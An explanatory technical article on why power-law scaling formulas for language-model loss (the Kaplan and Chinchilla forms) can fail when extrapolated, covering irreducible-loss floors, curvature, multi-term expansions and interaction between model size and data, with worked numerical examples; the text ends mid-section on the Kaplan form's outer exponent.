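# Why power-law scaling formulas can fail when extrapolated to larger models

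## Scaling laws and the two standard formulas

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For a language model, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the amount of computation. Researchers train a family of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to forecast how a much larger model will perform. Most such work on language models starts from one of two formulas. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the first in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind proposed its successor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The successor is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team built to test it.

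Both formulas closely match the small models they were fitted to. Whether they also match a model trained with a hundred times more compute depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in the algebra.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, L, also called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over text the model was not trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 1.94 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7.

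Three quantities go into the formulas. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. For the standard kind of language model, a dense transformer, in which every parameter works on every token, the three have a simple relation:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 in 6ND comes from counting operations. Running one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025),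 a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, points out that 6ND is less accurate when a model reads very long passages at once, because part of the computation per token grows with the length of the passage.

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model reads its training text once, so the number of distinct tokens, D, equals the number of tokens processed, T. The two differ if the model reads the text several times, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that in practice models often train on the same data repeatedly. Chinchilla itself repeated some of its sources, including Wikipedia, which it went through about 3.4 times.

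### Power laws and the floor under them

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln a − b·ln x, which is a straight line with slope −b. This is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes, and why Weng (2026) introduces the subject in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* as a straight line on a log-log plot.

A power law is useful for forecasting because each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−b). Kaplan and colleagues put b at 0.076 for model size, so with ample data, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. If b is constant, we can predict the loss of much larger models from a few small ones. If b changes with scale, those predictions will be off, and the change may be too small to notice across the small models.

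The slope of the total loss can't stay constant forever, because text is not fully predictable. Nobody, however well read, can be sure of the next word in "her name was". So many formulas add a constant:

L = E + a·x^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches as the resources grow without limit. In this kind of formula, the reducible loss, L − E, follows a straight line on a log-log plot, rather than L itself. Researchers estimate E by fitting it along with the other constants rather than measuring it directly, so any error in E carries over to a forecast for a large model.

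### Why anyone fits small runs

Laboratories extrapolate because training large models is expensive. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla's dimensions) takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, so the large run uses as much compute as 4,900 of the small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once. A laboratory therefore has to choose the model size, the amount of data and most other settings before it has seen any result at full scale. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes the usual solution, which is to relate a large model's loss to the losses of smaller, cheaper models of the same family.

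Pilot runs are the small runs used to fit the formula. Held-out runs are left out of the fit so that researchers can compare the formula's prediction with a measured loss. The recipe is everything that stays fixed across the pilot runs: the architecture, the data mixture, the optimizer and the rules for setting its hyperparameters.

Predicting the loss of a held-out run is interpolation if the run's model size and amount of data both fall within the range of the pilot runs, and extrapolation if either falls outside it. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, splits extrapolation into larger models, more data, and both at once, which it calls far extrapolation. Far extrapolation is closest to what a laboratory wants from a scaling law, but it has the fewest test runs because each one is expensive.

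Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the pilot runs a fitted formula can be trusted. Only 13 of those papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

### The Kaplan form

Kaplan and colleagues began with one resource at a time. With plenty of data, the loss fell as a power of model size; with a large model, it fell as a power of dataset size. They then joined the two in one formula:

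L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The fit to this joint formula gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. (Their separate one-variable fits gave somewhat different values, including 0.095 for α_D and 5.4 × 10¹³ for D_c, and papers that quote "the Kaplan constants" do not always make clear which set they mean.)

The first term in the brackets is large when the model is small, the second term, D_c/D, is large when data are scarce, and the outer exponent turns their sum into a loss. As D grows without limit, the data term vanishes, leaving L = (N_c/N)^(α_N), the plain power law in model size. As N grows without limit, the first term vanishes, leaving L = (D_c/D)^(α_D). Kaplan and colleagues designed the formula to have these limits. The constants N_c and D_c only set the overall scale and depend on the choice of vocabulary, so they have no meaning of their own.

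The linear dependence on 1/D inside the brackets has a weaker justification. Kaplan and colleagues argued that overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn accidental features of its dataset, should shrink like statistical noise, in proportion to 1/D. They called this principle speculative and relied mainly on how well the formula fit their data. The fit was excellent except at the smallest dataset they tested, about 20 million tokens, where it was poor.

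Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Their datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and D here means the number of distinct tokens. The standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six times the full dataset. For the joint fit, the team ended training once the loss on test text stopped falling.

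### The additive form

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The pilots behind it were over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (this time including embeddings) and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, or the gap between the ideal predictor and the best transformer of that size. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. This decomposition is standard in statistical learning theory. Theory also suggested that α and β would both be about one half, but the fitted values were well below that, so the case for the formula is mostly empirical.

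Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the last penalty depends on D alone, which does not follow from the decomposition. They reasoned that the convergence rate of this sort of training should not depend on the number of parameters. This assumption separates model size from data in their formula.

The constants depend on the training recipe and especially on the kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 models trained on programming code and obtained E = 0.22, α = 0.49 and β = 0.30. A lower E makes sense because code is much easier to predict than prose, but it means that researchers cannot assume E = 1.69 for a new dataset.

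### What the two forms share and where they part

| | Kaplan form | Additive form |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D) | E + A/N^α + B/D^β |
| Parameters in the pilots | 768 to 1.5 billion, without embeddings | 70 million to 16 billion, with embeddings |
| Tokens in the pilots | 22 million to 23 billion | 5 billion to 500 billion |
| Meaning of D | Distinct tokens, possibly reread | Tokens seen once |
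| Can more N or D raise the loss? | No | No |
| Floor | None; the loss tends to zero | E = 1.69 |
| Does the value of data depend on N? | Yes | No |

In both formulas, N and D appear only in denominators with positive exponents, so adding parameters or data always lowers the predicted loss, however lopsided the combination. Neither formula can therefore describe a larger model that does worse on the same data, whatever its constants. For Kaplan and colleagues, the assumption that loss always falls with size came partly from how they trained. They stopped each run when its test loss stopped improving, so they expected larger models always to do better.

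Only the additive form has a floor on the loss. In the Kaplan form, the loss tends to zero as N and D grow together, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in the range of models they trained.

Only the Kaplan form lets model size and data interact. The additive form sums a separate penalty for each, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the predicted gap in loss between two data budgets therefore does not depend on N. With the published constants, for example, going from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.060 nats, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion.

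The outer exponent in the Kaplan form makes additional data reduce the loss more for larger models. With the joint-fit constants, doubling the data from 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.046 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model, but by only about 0.003 nats, some sixteen times less, for a 10-million-parameter model. The smaller model gains less because its parameter term is much larger than the data term inside the brackets. Any formula in which the benefit of more data depends on model size in this way is a coupled form.

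The two papers also recommend different splits of a compute budget between N and D, but much of that disagreement comes from how each team trained its small runs.

### Measuring how wrong a prediction is

Three error measures recur in this literature. The easiest to read is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n runs with measured loss L and predicted loss L̂,

MAPE = (100/n) · Σ |L̂ − L| / L

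A MAPE of 2 means that the predictions miss by 2% on average. The log RMSE is the square root of the average of (ln L̂ − ln L)². For small errors a difference in logarithms is nearly the same as a relative error, so a log RMSE of 0.02 also means a typical miss of about 2%, except that squaring gives one very bad prediction more weight than several mediocre ones. (Some papers report plain RMSE instead, as *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) does for a held-out model of 1.7 billion parameters.)

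R², the coefficient of determination, compares a formula's errors with the spread of the data:

R² = 1 − Σ(L − L̂)² / Σ(L − L̄)²

where L̄ is the mean measured loss. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. Scaling-law fits routinely reach 0.99 or more, and this is much less impressive than it sounds.

This is partly because pilot runs cover several orders of magnitude, so their losses vary widely and the denominator in R² is large. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, an R² of 0.995 still leaves a typical error of 0.3 × √0.005, or about 0.02 nats, which is 1% of a loss of 2 nats. As the conversion below shows, a 1% error is not small for a large model.

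A formula can also fit well because its free constants adjust to the data. If the true curve bends slightly and the formula doesn't, the fitting procedure picks a slope and floor that compromise across the pilot runs. The residuals within the pilot range are then small and the R² is high. Beyond that range, no data constrain the fit, and its predictions drift away from the true curve.

Videau and colleagues fitted the additive form to part of a grid of 404 runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced a rival formula named Farseer. On held-out runs inside the fitted range, R² was 0.995 and MAPE was 0.77%. On seven runs beyond the range in both size and data, MAPE was 2.46%, about three times as large, an increase that the high R² inside the range had not indicated. They report R² only for interpolation because the extrapolation sets contain few runs, with similar losses. This makes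 the denominator of R² tiny, so R² varies widely and can fall far below zero even when the percentage errors are modest.

### What one percent of loss is worth

A miss of 2% or 3% sounds harmless. To see whether it is, it helps to ask how much compute would have moved the loss by the same amount. Chinchilla's dimensions, N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, and the published constants of the additive form give:

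- parameter penalty: 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.0835
- data penalty: 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.1632
- loss: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

The floor makes up 87% of this. Only 0.247 nats are left for any amount of further scaling to remove.

Doubling the compute by multiplying N and D each by √2 lowers the penalties to 0.0742 and 0.1481 and the loss to 1.912, a drop of just under 1.3%. Doubling only D would lower the loss by 1.5%, and doubling only N by 0.9%, so the gain is small however the extra compute is divided. With five times the original compute, again scaling N and D equally, the loss is 1.884, 2.7% lower than at the start.

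Under these constants, a model whose loss is 2.7% lower than forecast matches the formula's prediction for a run with almost five times the compute. A model whose loss is 2.7% higher matches the prediction for a run with 3.6 times less compute. Even a 1% improvement in loss corresponds to 1.7 times the compute. These differences are large because compute can change only the reducible loss, and 2.7% of the total loss is 21% of the reducible loss.

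For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varied by roughly 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary starting value. If the loss of large runs varied as much, chance alone would change it by nearly as much as doubling compute does here.

All these figures are illustrative. The example is an extrapolation, since 70 billion parameters is more than four times the size of the largest pilot model and 1.4 trillion tokens is nearly three times the length of the longest pilot run. The published constants are also rounded, and the formula is unusually sensitive to that rounding. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered more precise values (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and calculated that rounding β alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the precise values, the loss at Chinchilla's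 dimensions is 1.921 instead of 1.937, a 0.8% difference due entirely to rounding.

The compute equivalent of a given loss reduction depends even more on the floor, E. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained by refitting the formula, including an E of 1.82, the same 2.7% reduction is equivalent to using about ten times the compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law for compute, in which the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with no floor, it is equivalent to using only 1.7 times the compute.

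## Curvature: why the log-log slope changes with scale

Curvature means that the slope of a log-log plot changes with scale. Measured losses bend on such a plot because the loss has a floor, and the part above the floor may not follow a single power law either.

### How a floor bends the line

Take the power law with a floor, with compute as the resource:

L = E + k·C^(−a)

The log-log slope is d ln L/d ln C, which equals (C/L)·(dL/dC). Differentiating the formula gives C·(dL/dC) = −a·k·C^(−a), and k·C^(−a) is just the reducible loss, L − E. So

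slope = −a(L − E)/L = −a(1 − E/L)

While L is many times E, the slope is close to −a and the plot looks straight. As L approaches E, the slope approaches zero. The exponent a stays the same, but each doubling of compute removes a smaller fraction of the loss.

Differentiating once more shows that the slope changes fastest at L = 2E, which is a loss of 3.4 for a floor of 1.7 nats. This is close to the predicted loss of the smallest Chinchilla pilot runs. With its published constants, the additive form predicts 3.35 for a model with 70 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens, the bottom of both pilot ranges.

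Suppose that E = 1.7, a = 0.15, and the reducible loss starts at 2.0. The total loss then starts at 3.7, and the log-log slope starts at −0.15 × 2.0/3.7, or about −0.081. A straight line fitted at the start keeps that slope at every scale.

| Compute relative to the start | Loss on the curve | Slope of the curve | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | −0.081 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.12 | −0.068 | 3.07 |
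| 100 | 2.70 | −0.056 | 2.55 |
| 10⁴ | 2.20 | −0.034 | 1.75 |
| 10⁶ | 1.95 | −0.019 | 1.21 |

With 10 times more compute, the line is only 1.5% too low. With 10⁴ times more, it is 20% too low, and with 10⁶ times more, it predicts 1.21, which is below the floor and therefore impossible in this example.

Kaplan and colleagues' pure power law for compute and the Chinchilla law nearly agree at lower compute but diverge as compute grows. A 2022 forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, plots the two together, with N and D in the Chinchilla law both growing as the square root of compute. The post's formulas give losses of 2.64 for the power law and 2.61 for Chinchilla at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 2.10 and 2.14 at 10²², and 1.66 and 1.91 at 10²⁴. The power law's 1.66 is already below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69.

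Leaving out the floor also distorts the fitted exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted loss against size for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models that all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Without a floor, the exponent was nearly a factor of two smaller, and the mean squared error of the fit was almost ten times larger. Similarly, in the worked example, a line through the starting point has a slope of 0.081, while the true exponent is 0.15. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that a plot of total loss on logarithmic axes should be visibly curved. Subtracting E first would straighten it, but only with an extremely accurate value of E, because near the floor a small error in E is a large fraction of the remaining loss.

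The loss also plateaus when there is very little data, because a model can do no better than a best guess. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore limits the power law to the interval between this early plateau and the floor, and describes an exponent as a property of one family of models over the fitted interval.

### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Over a short range, the floor and the exponent are hard to separate. Suppose the runs give only the loss and its log-log slope at one point. In the example, L = 3.7 and the slope is −0.081, which fixes only the product a(L − E), at 0.30. An exponent of 0.081 with no floor fits these values, as does 0.15 with a floor of 1.7 or 0.25 with a floor of 2.5. A higher floor requires a higher exponent, and only the curvature can distinguish the pairs.

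*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports this problem in fits to six runs per system over about one decade of compute. The fitted floor traded off strongly against the slope, and lowering the floor lowered every exponent. Comparisons between exponents were less sensitive to the floor. At every floor the study tried, the system without a separate image-processing network had a steeper exponent on image-and-text data than the system with one.

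A slowly decaying term can also take the place of the floor altogether. Let x be compute relative to the start, and consider

L = 2.31·x^(−0.02) + 1.39·x^(−0.184)

This formula has no floor, but from x = 1 to x = 100 it stays within 0.001 nats of the curve in the table. That is far less than the chance variation between otherwise identical training runs, so you could not distinguish the two using any realistic set of pilot runs in that range. At a million times the starting compute they differ by 0.09 nats, and beyond ten million times that compute this formula drops below 1.7 and keeps falling.

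Published fits have the same ambiguity. Videau and colleagues fitted both the additive form and their own coupled form to each of two grids of runs. On the Farseer grid, E was 0.45 with the additive form and 0.03 with the coupled form. On their own grid, the values were 1.75 and 1.14. E varied by no more than about 0.06 when they refitted the same formula to different subsets of the runs, so the usual error bar leaves out most of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of formula.

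Videau and colleagues say that an E near zero does not prove that the loss has no floor. In their formula, the reducible part of the loss decays more slowly at large scale, so it can fit flattening that the additive form can fit only with a larger E. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't determine how much of the measured loss is floor.

*Scaling Laws for Code* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar result. The Farseer formula gave a floor of 0.0000008 on the same runs that gave the additive form its floor of 0.22. Its average error was also slightly lower (0.82% against 1.03%). The paper suggests on this basis that scaling may have no ceiling. It also argues that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in any finite collection of text, so the token that follows it is fully determined and the entropy is close to zero.

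That argument is weak because it concerns the training text, which a model could predict perfectly by memorizing it. The loss in a scaling law is measured on unseen text, where the next token remains uncertain however rare the preceding passage is. The study's measurements don't settle the question either, because the lowest loss among three larger runs that it used as a check was 0.254, above both candidate floors.

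A fit can also produce a floor where there is none. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated error curves whose true floor was exactly zero, sampled them about as densely as typical published curves, and fitted a power law plus a constant. The fitted floor made up anywhere from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the simulated curve. In 117 published curves covering several kinds of error and resource, the fitted floor made up a median of 96% of the error, but the zero-floor simulations could also produce a value that high. Ignatov compares the problem to estimating a cure rate from a trial that follows patients for only a few years and so cannot separate those who are cured from those who will relapse later.

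A fitted E is therefore poor evidence about where scaling stops. A model might score below the 1.69 fitted in the Chinchilla law, and loss might not fall forever even if a fit gives E = 0. A true floor above zero is a reasonable belief because text surely has some irreducible uncertainty, whatever value of E a fit gives. The runs do determine how quickly the loss is falling at the largest scale trained.

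### Several power laws at once

Even if the irreducible loss were known exactly, the reducible loss might not follow a straight line on a log-log plot. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, argue that the reducible loss at finite size is a sum of several power laws, and that a single power law appears only in the limit of very large models.

Their theory treats the data as a long list of patterns of decreasing importance. A network with N parameters resolves the patterns down to a cutoff that moves further along the list as N grows, and it captures patterns near the cutoff only partly. Adding up the error from everything it misses gives, apart from smaller terms,

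L − E = A₀·N^(−α) + A₁·N^(−(α+g)) + A₂·N^(−(α+f))

A₀ is positive, and its term decays most slowly, so it dominates at large N. The A₁ term is also positive and comes from a correction to how fast the patterns decline in importance, which depends on the geometry of the data. The A₂ term is negative and comes from the gradual cutoff. In the case the paper studies most closely, f is larger than g, so A₂ matters mainly for small models. The local exponent then starts below α, rises above it, and falls back toward it. Pilot runs in the range where the local exponent is above α yield too steep an exponent, so forecasts from them are too optimistic.

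Two positive terms are enough to show the drift. The local exponent is then an average of the two exponents, weighted by each term's share of the reducible loss. If the exponents are 0.2 and 0.5 and the terms start out equal, the average is 0.35. After N has grown by a factor of 10⁴, the faster-decaying term has nearly vanished and the average is 0.22. A single power law fitted at the start would predict less than half of the remaining reducible loss.

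The best split of compute between model size and data also changes with scale. Under the additive form, the compute-optimal model size grows as C^η, where η = β/(α + β) is the same at every scale (0.45 with the published constants). Zhao and Ren show that with several power laws on each side, α and β become weighted averages that change with scale. If the parameter side contains a mixture of exponents, its average falls as models grow, so η rises and the optimum moves toward larger models. A mixture on the data side has the opposite effect. They expect a mixture in the data because models learn web text, code and mathematics at different rates, and the kinds learned quickly stop contributing first. They also prove that an interaction between size and data does not by itself make η change with scale.

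The theory describes an idealized learner, close to a linear regression on a fixed set of features, and approximates the cross-entropy loss by a quadratic near the best solution. Zhao and Ren checked the expansion on 45 artificial lists of patterns. On the 36 lists in their main test, its median error was less than 0.001%, compared with 27% for a single power law. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether trained transformers follow the same three terms. On real models, Zhao and Ren could not fit all the terms reliably.

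### Why fitting more terms backfires

Even if the true curve is a sum of several powers, fitting several powers to data from a narrow range usually makes the forecast worse. Over a tenfold range of N, N^(−0.3) and N^(−0.4) have nearly the same shape, so raising the coefficient of one and lowering that of the other has almost no effect on the fit. Small errors in the measured losses therefore cause large errors in the coefficients, which largely cancel inside the pilot range but not outside it.

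Zhao and Ren showed that if the data follow one power law plus a floor, then no number of runs can determine more than five combinations of the seven constants in a fit with three power laws and a floor. Fixing the gaps between the exponents leaves five constants, but each halving of the pilot runs' logarithmic range still makes the worst-determined combination about four times harder to estimate.

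They then tried it on Pythia, fitting the five smallest models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and predicting the loss on the three largest (2.8 to 12 billion). They measured loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Formula | Error on the pilot runs | Error on the three largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Power law plus floor | 2.7% | 5.9% |
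| Five-term version of the full expansion | 2.1% | 33.4% |

Each added term reduces the error on the pilot models, but the error on the larger models falls and then rises steeply. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text with duplicates removed, the three errors on the larger models were 22.1%, 10.2% and 23.3%. Even the smallest of these errors is large for a scaling-law forecast, and the test has only five pilot sizes, spanning a factor of 20.

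Zhao and Ren use differencing to find good starting values for the fit that does work, a power law plus a floor. They take runs whose sizes grow by a constant factor and subtract each loss from the one before. The floor is the same in every run, so it cancels. In their example, the losses at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute are 3.700, 3.116 and 2.702, so the drops are 0.584 and 0.414. Their ratio, 0.708, equals 10^(−a), so a = 0.15. The first drop then gives the reducible loss, 2.0, and subtracting that from 3.7 gives the floor, 1.7.

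The method is exact when the losses are exact, but small errors in them change the result a lot. If the middle loss is 0.02 nats too high, the method gives an exponent of 0.11 and a floor of 1.26, and if it is 0.02 nats too low, the method gives 0.19 and 1.97. Zhao and Ren therefore recommend at least doubling the size each time, and they use the result only as the starting point for an ordinary fit to all the runs. Differencing makes the calculation more stable, but by their own analysis it adds no information about the floor.

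An older method, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), smoothly joins several power-law segments with different slopes. The paper reports that a few breaks between segments are often enough and that the extrapolations are quite accurate. With enough segments, such a formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Fitting the formula to pilot runs also can't locate a break that lies beyond the largest run.

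### The log-quadratic surface

Curvature can also go into the formula directly. With u = ln N and v = ln D, the log-quadratic surface is

ln L = c₀ + c₁u + c₂v + c₃u² + c₄v² + c₅uv

Without the last three terms, this is a plain power law in N and D. The squared terms let the slope along each axis change steadily, and the uv term lets the effect of model size depend on the amount of data. The formula has no floor to estimate, and ln L is linear in the six constants, so ordinary regression can find them without starting values. Zhao and Ren fitted this surface to the smaller Chinchilla runs, and it predicted the larger ones better than a power law did.

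The surface's weakness is that a parabola cannot level off. If c₃ is positive, as it must be for the slope in N to flatten, the slope reaches zero at some size, and beyond that the predicted loss rises. If c₃ is negative, the predicted loss falls faster and faster without limit. In the worked example, a parabola through the logarithms of the losses at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute predicts 2.22 at 10⁴ times, close to the true 2.20 and far better than the straight line's 1.75. But it reaches its lowest point, 2.05, at about two million times the starting compute and then turns upward, although the true curve is still falling. Because this rise comes from the quadratic form, someone who sees the surface predict that a larger model will do worse should first check how far that model lies from the runs used in the fit.

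### One recipe, one curve

A power law plus a constant still usually describes the curve well if a laboratory fixes its recipe and scales model size and data together. Videau and colleagues tested this on the Farseer grid by sorting runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters. Within each group they fitted L = E + A·C^(−a) to the runs that used less compute and predicted the eight that used the most. The average error was 0.99%. For ratios between 10 and 40, which are around the compute-optimal split, it was 0.77%, lower than for any formula they fitted to all the ratios at once.

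The additive form helps to explain why. At a fixed ratio of N to D, both grow as the square root of compute, so its two penalties shrink as C^(−0.17) and C^(−0.14). The sum of two powers with such close exponents is hard to distinguish from a single power. The constants of the single curve absorb the small curvature that remains, and they only have to do so at that one ratio.

Barkeshli and colleagues found further support for a power law plus a constant in a wide set of small experiments on language and artificial sequences. In nearly all of them, its mean squared error was at least five times smaller than that of the best exponential curve, which also has a floor and the same number of constants.

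These tests cover a modest range, though. The largest run in the main Farseer grid used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, some 140 times less than Chinchilla. A laboratory also cannot use a curve fitted to one recipe to choose between recipes, because the constants apply only to that recipe. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data with a separate curve in D for each model size, which reduced the squared error to about a sixth of the additive form's but required many more constants. The additive form assumes that all models share one data exponent, but in these fits the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on model size.

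## Interaction between model size and data

The additive form uses the same data exponent for every model size, so it cannot represent the varying exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues found when they fitted each Chinchilla model size separately. Any formula that adds a function of model size to a function of data has this limitation, whether or not the functions are power laws.

### What adding the two penalties implies

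Suppose that

L(N, D) = f(N) + g(D) + E

where f and g are any smooth functions. Differentiating with respect to D removes f and E, which leaves ∂L/∂D = g′(D). Nothing in g′(D) depends on N, so differentiating again with respect to N gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = 0

for every model size and every amount of data. The functions could be power laws, sums of power laws or curves drawn by hand, and the mixed derivative would still be exactly zero.

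Going from D₁ to D₂ tokens therefore lowers the loss by g(D₁) − g(D₂) for a model of any size, as it did with the Chinchilla constants. Likewise, going from N₁ to N₂ parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is trained on a billion tokens or a trillion.

Four runs are enough to test this. Train two model sizes on two data budgets each and compute

I = [L(N₁, D₁) − L(N₁, D₂)] − [L(N₂, D₁) − L(N₂, D₂)]

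where N₂ is the larger model and D₂ the larger budget. I is the small model's gain from extra data minus the large model's gain. The floor cancels, so the test doesn't need an estimate of E. An additive formula requires I = 0, and a negative I means that extra data help the larger model more.

For a sense of scale, we can use the constants that *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* obtained for a coupled formula, the Skaling law, which is set out in full below. They give these losses:

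| | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 3.02 | 2.89 | 0.13 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.46 | 2.23 | 0.23 |

Here I is about −0.10. The least-squares additive fit to these four numbers is off by a quarter of that for each one, or 0.024 nats, about 1% of the loss. The fit is too high when the model and the budget are both small or both large, and too low in the other two cases.

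### The pattern of errors

On a full grid of runs, the same mismatch produces errors in the shape of a saddle. Let x and y be a run's distances from the centre of the grid, measured in ln N and ln D. Near the centre, any smooth loss surface is approximately

L ≈ L₀ + px + qy + rx² + sy² + cxy

An additive formula can match every term except cxy, because each of the others involves only one variable. This term is zero along the middle row and middle column of the grid and largest in magnitude at the corners. It has one sign in the two corners where size and data are both small or both large, and the opposite sign in the other two.

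Videau and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted the additive form to the Farseer grid. The errors were small in the interior and grew to several percent in the corners, where size and data were most out of proportion. Their coupled formula, which has one more constant, had a smaller error than the additive form on 76% of the runs, and on about a third of them the error was at least four times smaller.

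*Predictable Scale* explains that the additive form fits mid-sized models best because its constants B and β are the same for every model size. The fitted constants reflect an average response to data, which is close to the true response only for mid-sized models. The paper also reports that the additive form predicts too low a loss at small D and too high a loss at large D, as happens with the 1-billion-parameter model in the four-run example.

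In the OpenEuroLLM runs, the residuals of the additive fit rise with D for small models and fall with D for large ones. If a residual is the measured loss minus the predicted loss, this again matches the example, where the additive prediction for the small model starts too high and ends too low. Bad tuning is an unlikely cause of the pattern, because for each pair of N and D the study trained with at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size and kept the lowest loss.

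### Measuring the interaction directly

Residuals depend on how well someone fitted the additive form. Differences between neighbouring runs don't, and *Predictable Scale* used them to look for an interaction before choosing any formula. Neighbouring sizes and budgets in its grid differ by a factor of √2, so the paper computed

Δ_D = L(N, D) − L(N, √2·D)
Δ_N = L(N, D) − L(√2·N, D)

Δ_D cancels every term that depends on N alone, and Δ_N cancels every term that depends on D alone. If the additive form were right, Δ_D would show no trend against N at fixed D, and Δ_N would show none against D at fixed N. Both showed clear trends. On logarithmic axes, straight-line fits had an R² of 0.75 for Δ_D against N and 0.85 for Δ_N against D. The trends that every formula predicts, Δ_D against D and Δ_N against N, had R² values of 0.98 and 0.87.

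Videau and colleagues estimated derivatives instead. Around each run they fitted a small polynomial to the neighbouring runs, with closer runs weighted more heavily, and read the slopes off its coefficients. They then summarized the slopes with two straight-line fits:

ln|∂L/∂N| = α_N·ln N + γ_N·ln D + c_N
ln|∂L/∂D| = γ_D·ln N + α_D·ln D + c_D

Here α_N and α_D are slopes of the derivatives and are unrelated to the exponents in the Kaplan form. Both were about −1.3, so the benefit of adding either resource shrinks steadily as that resource grows. In an additive formula γ_N and γ_D are zero, but the estimates were 0.13 and 0.07. With ten times more data, a small increase in model size therefore lowers the loss by about 35% more than before, and with ten times more parameters, a small increase in data lowers it by about 17% more.

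These cross-slopes are modest, and Videau and colleagues remark that the surface looks nearly separable from the first derivatives alone. They therefore also estimated the mixed derivative, which was non-zero across the whole grid, mostly negative, and shrank roughly as N^(−1.1)·D^(−1.1). The non-zero values are weak evidence of an interaction, since an estimate from noisy runs is almost never exactly zero. The consistent sign and smooth decay are better evidence, because noise would produce neither.

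Anyone repeating this analysis should watch for a trap in the logarithms. It is natural to fit the local polynomial to z = ln L as a function of x = ln N and y = ln D, but the coefficient of xy in that polynomial is not the mixed derivative of the loss. The two are related by

∂²L/∂N∂D = (L/ND)·(∂²z/∂x∂y + (∂z/∂x)(∂z/∂y))

The slopes of ln L with respect to log model size and log data are both negative, so their product is positive. If the loss is additive in size and data, the cross-term in ln L must cancel that product, so it is negative even though size and data don't interact. A negative cross-term alone is therefore not evidence of interaction. One can test for interaction by checking whether the cross-term plus the product of the slopes differs from zero, or by taking finite differences of the loss itself.

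### The outer exponent in the Kaplan form

The oldest coupled form is the one from Kaplan and colleagues:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

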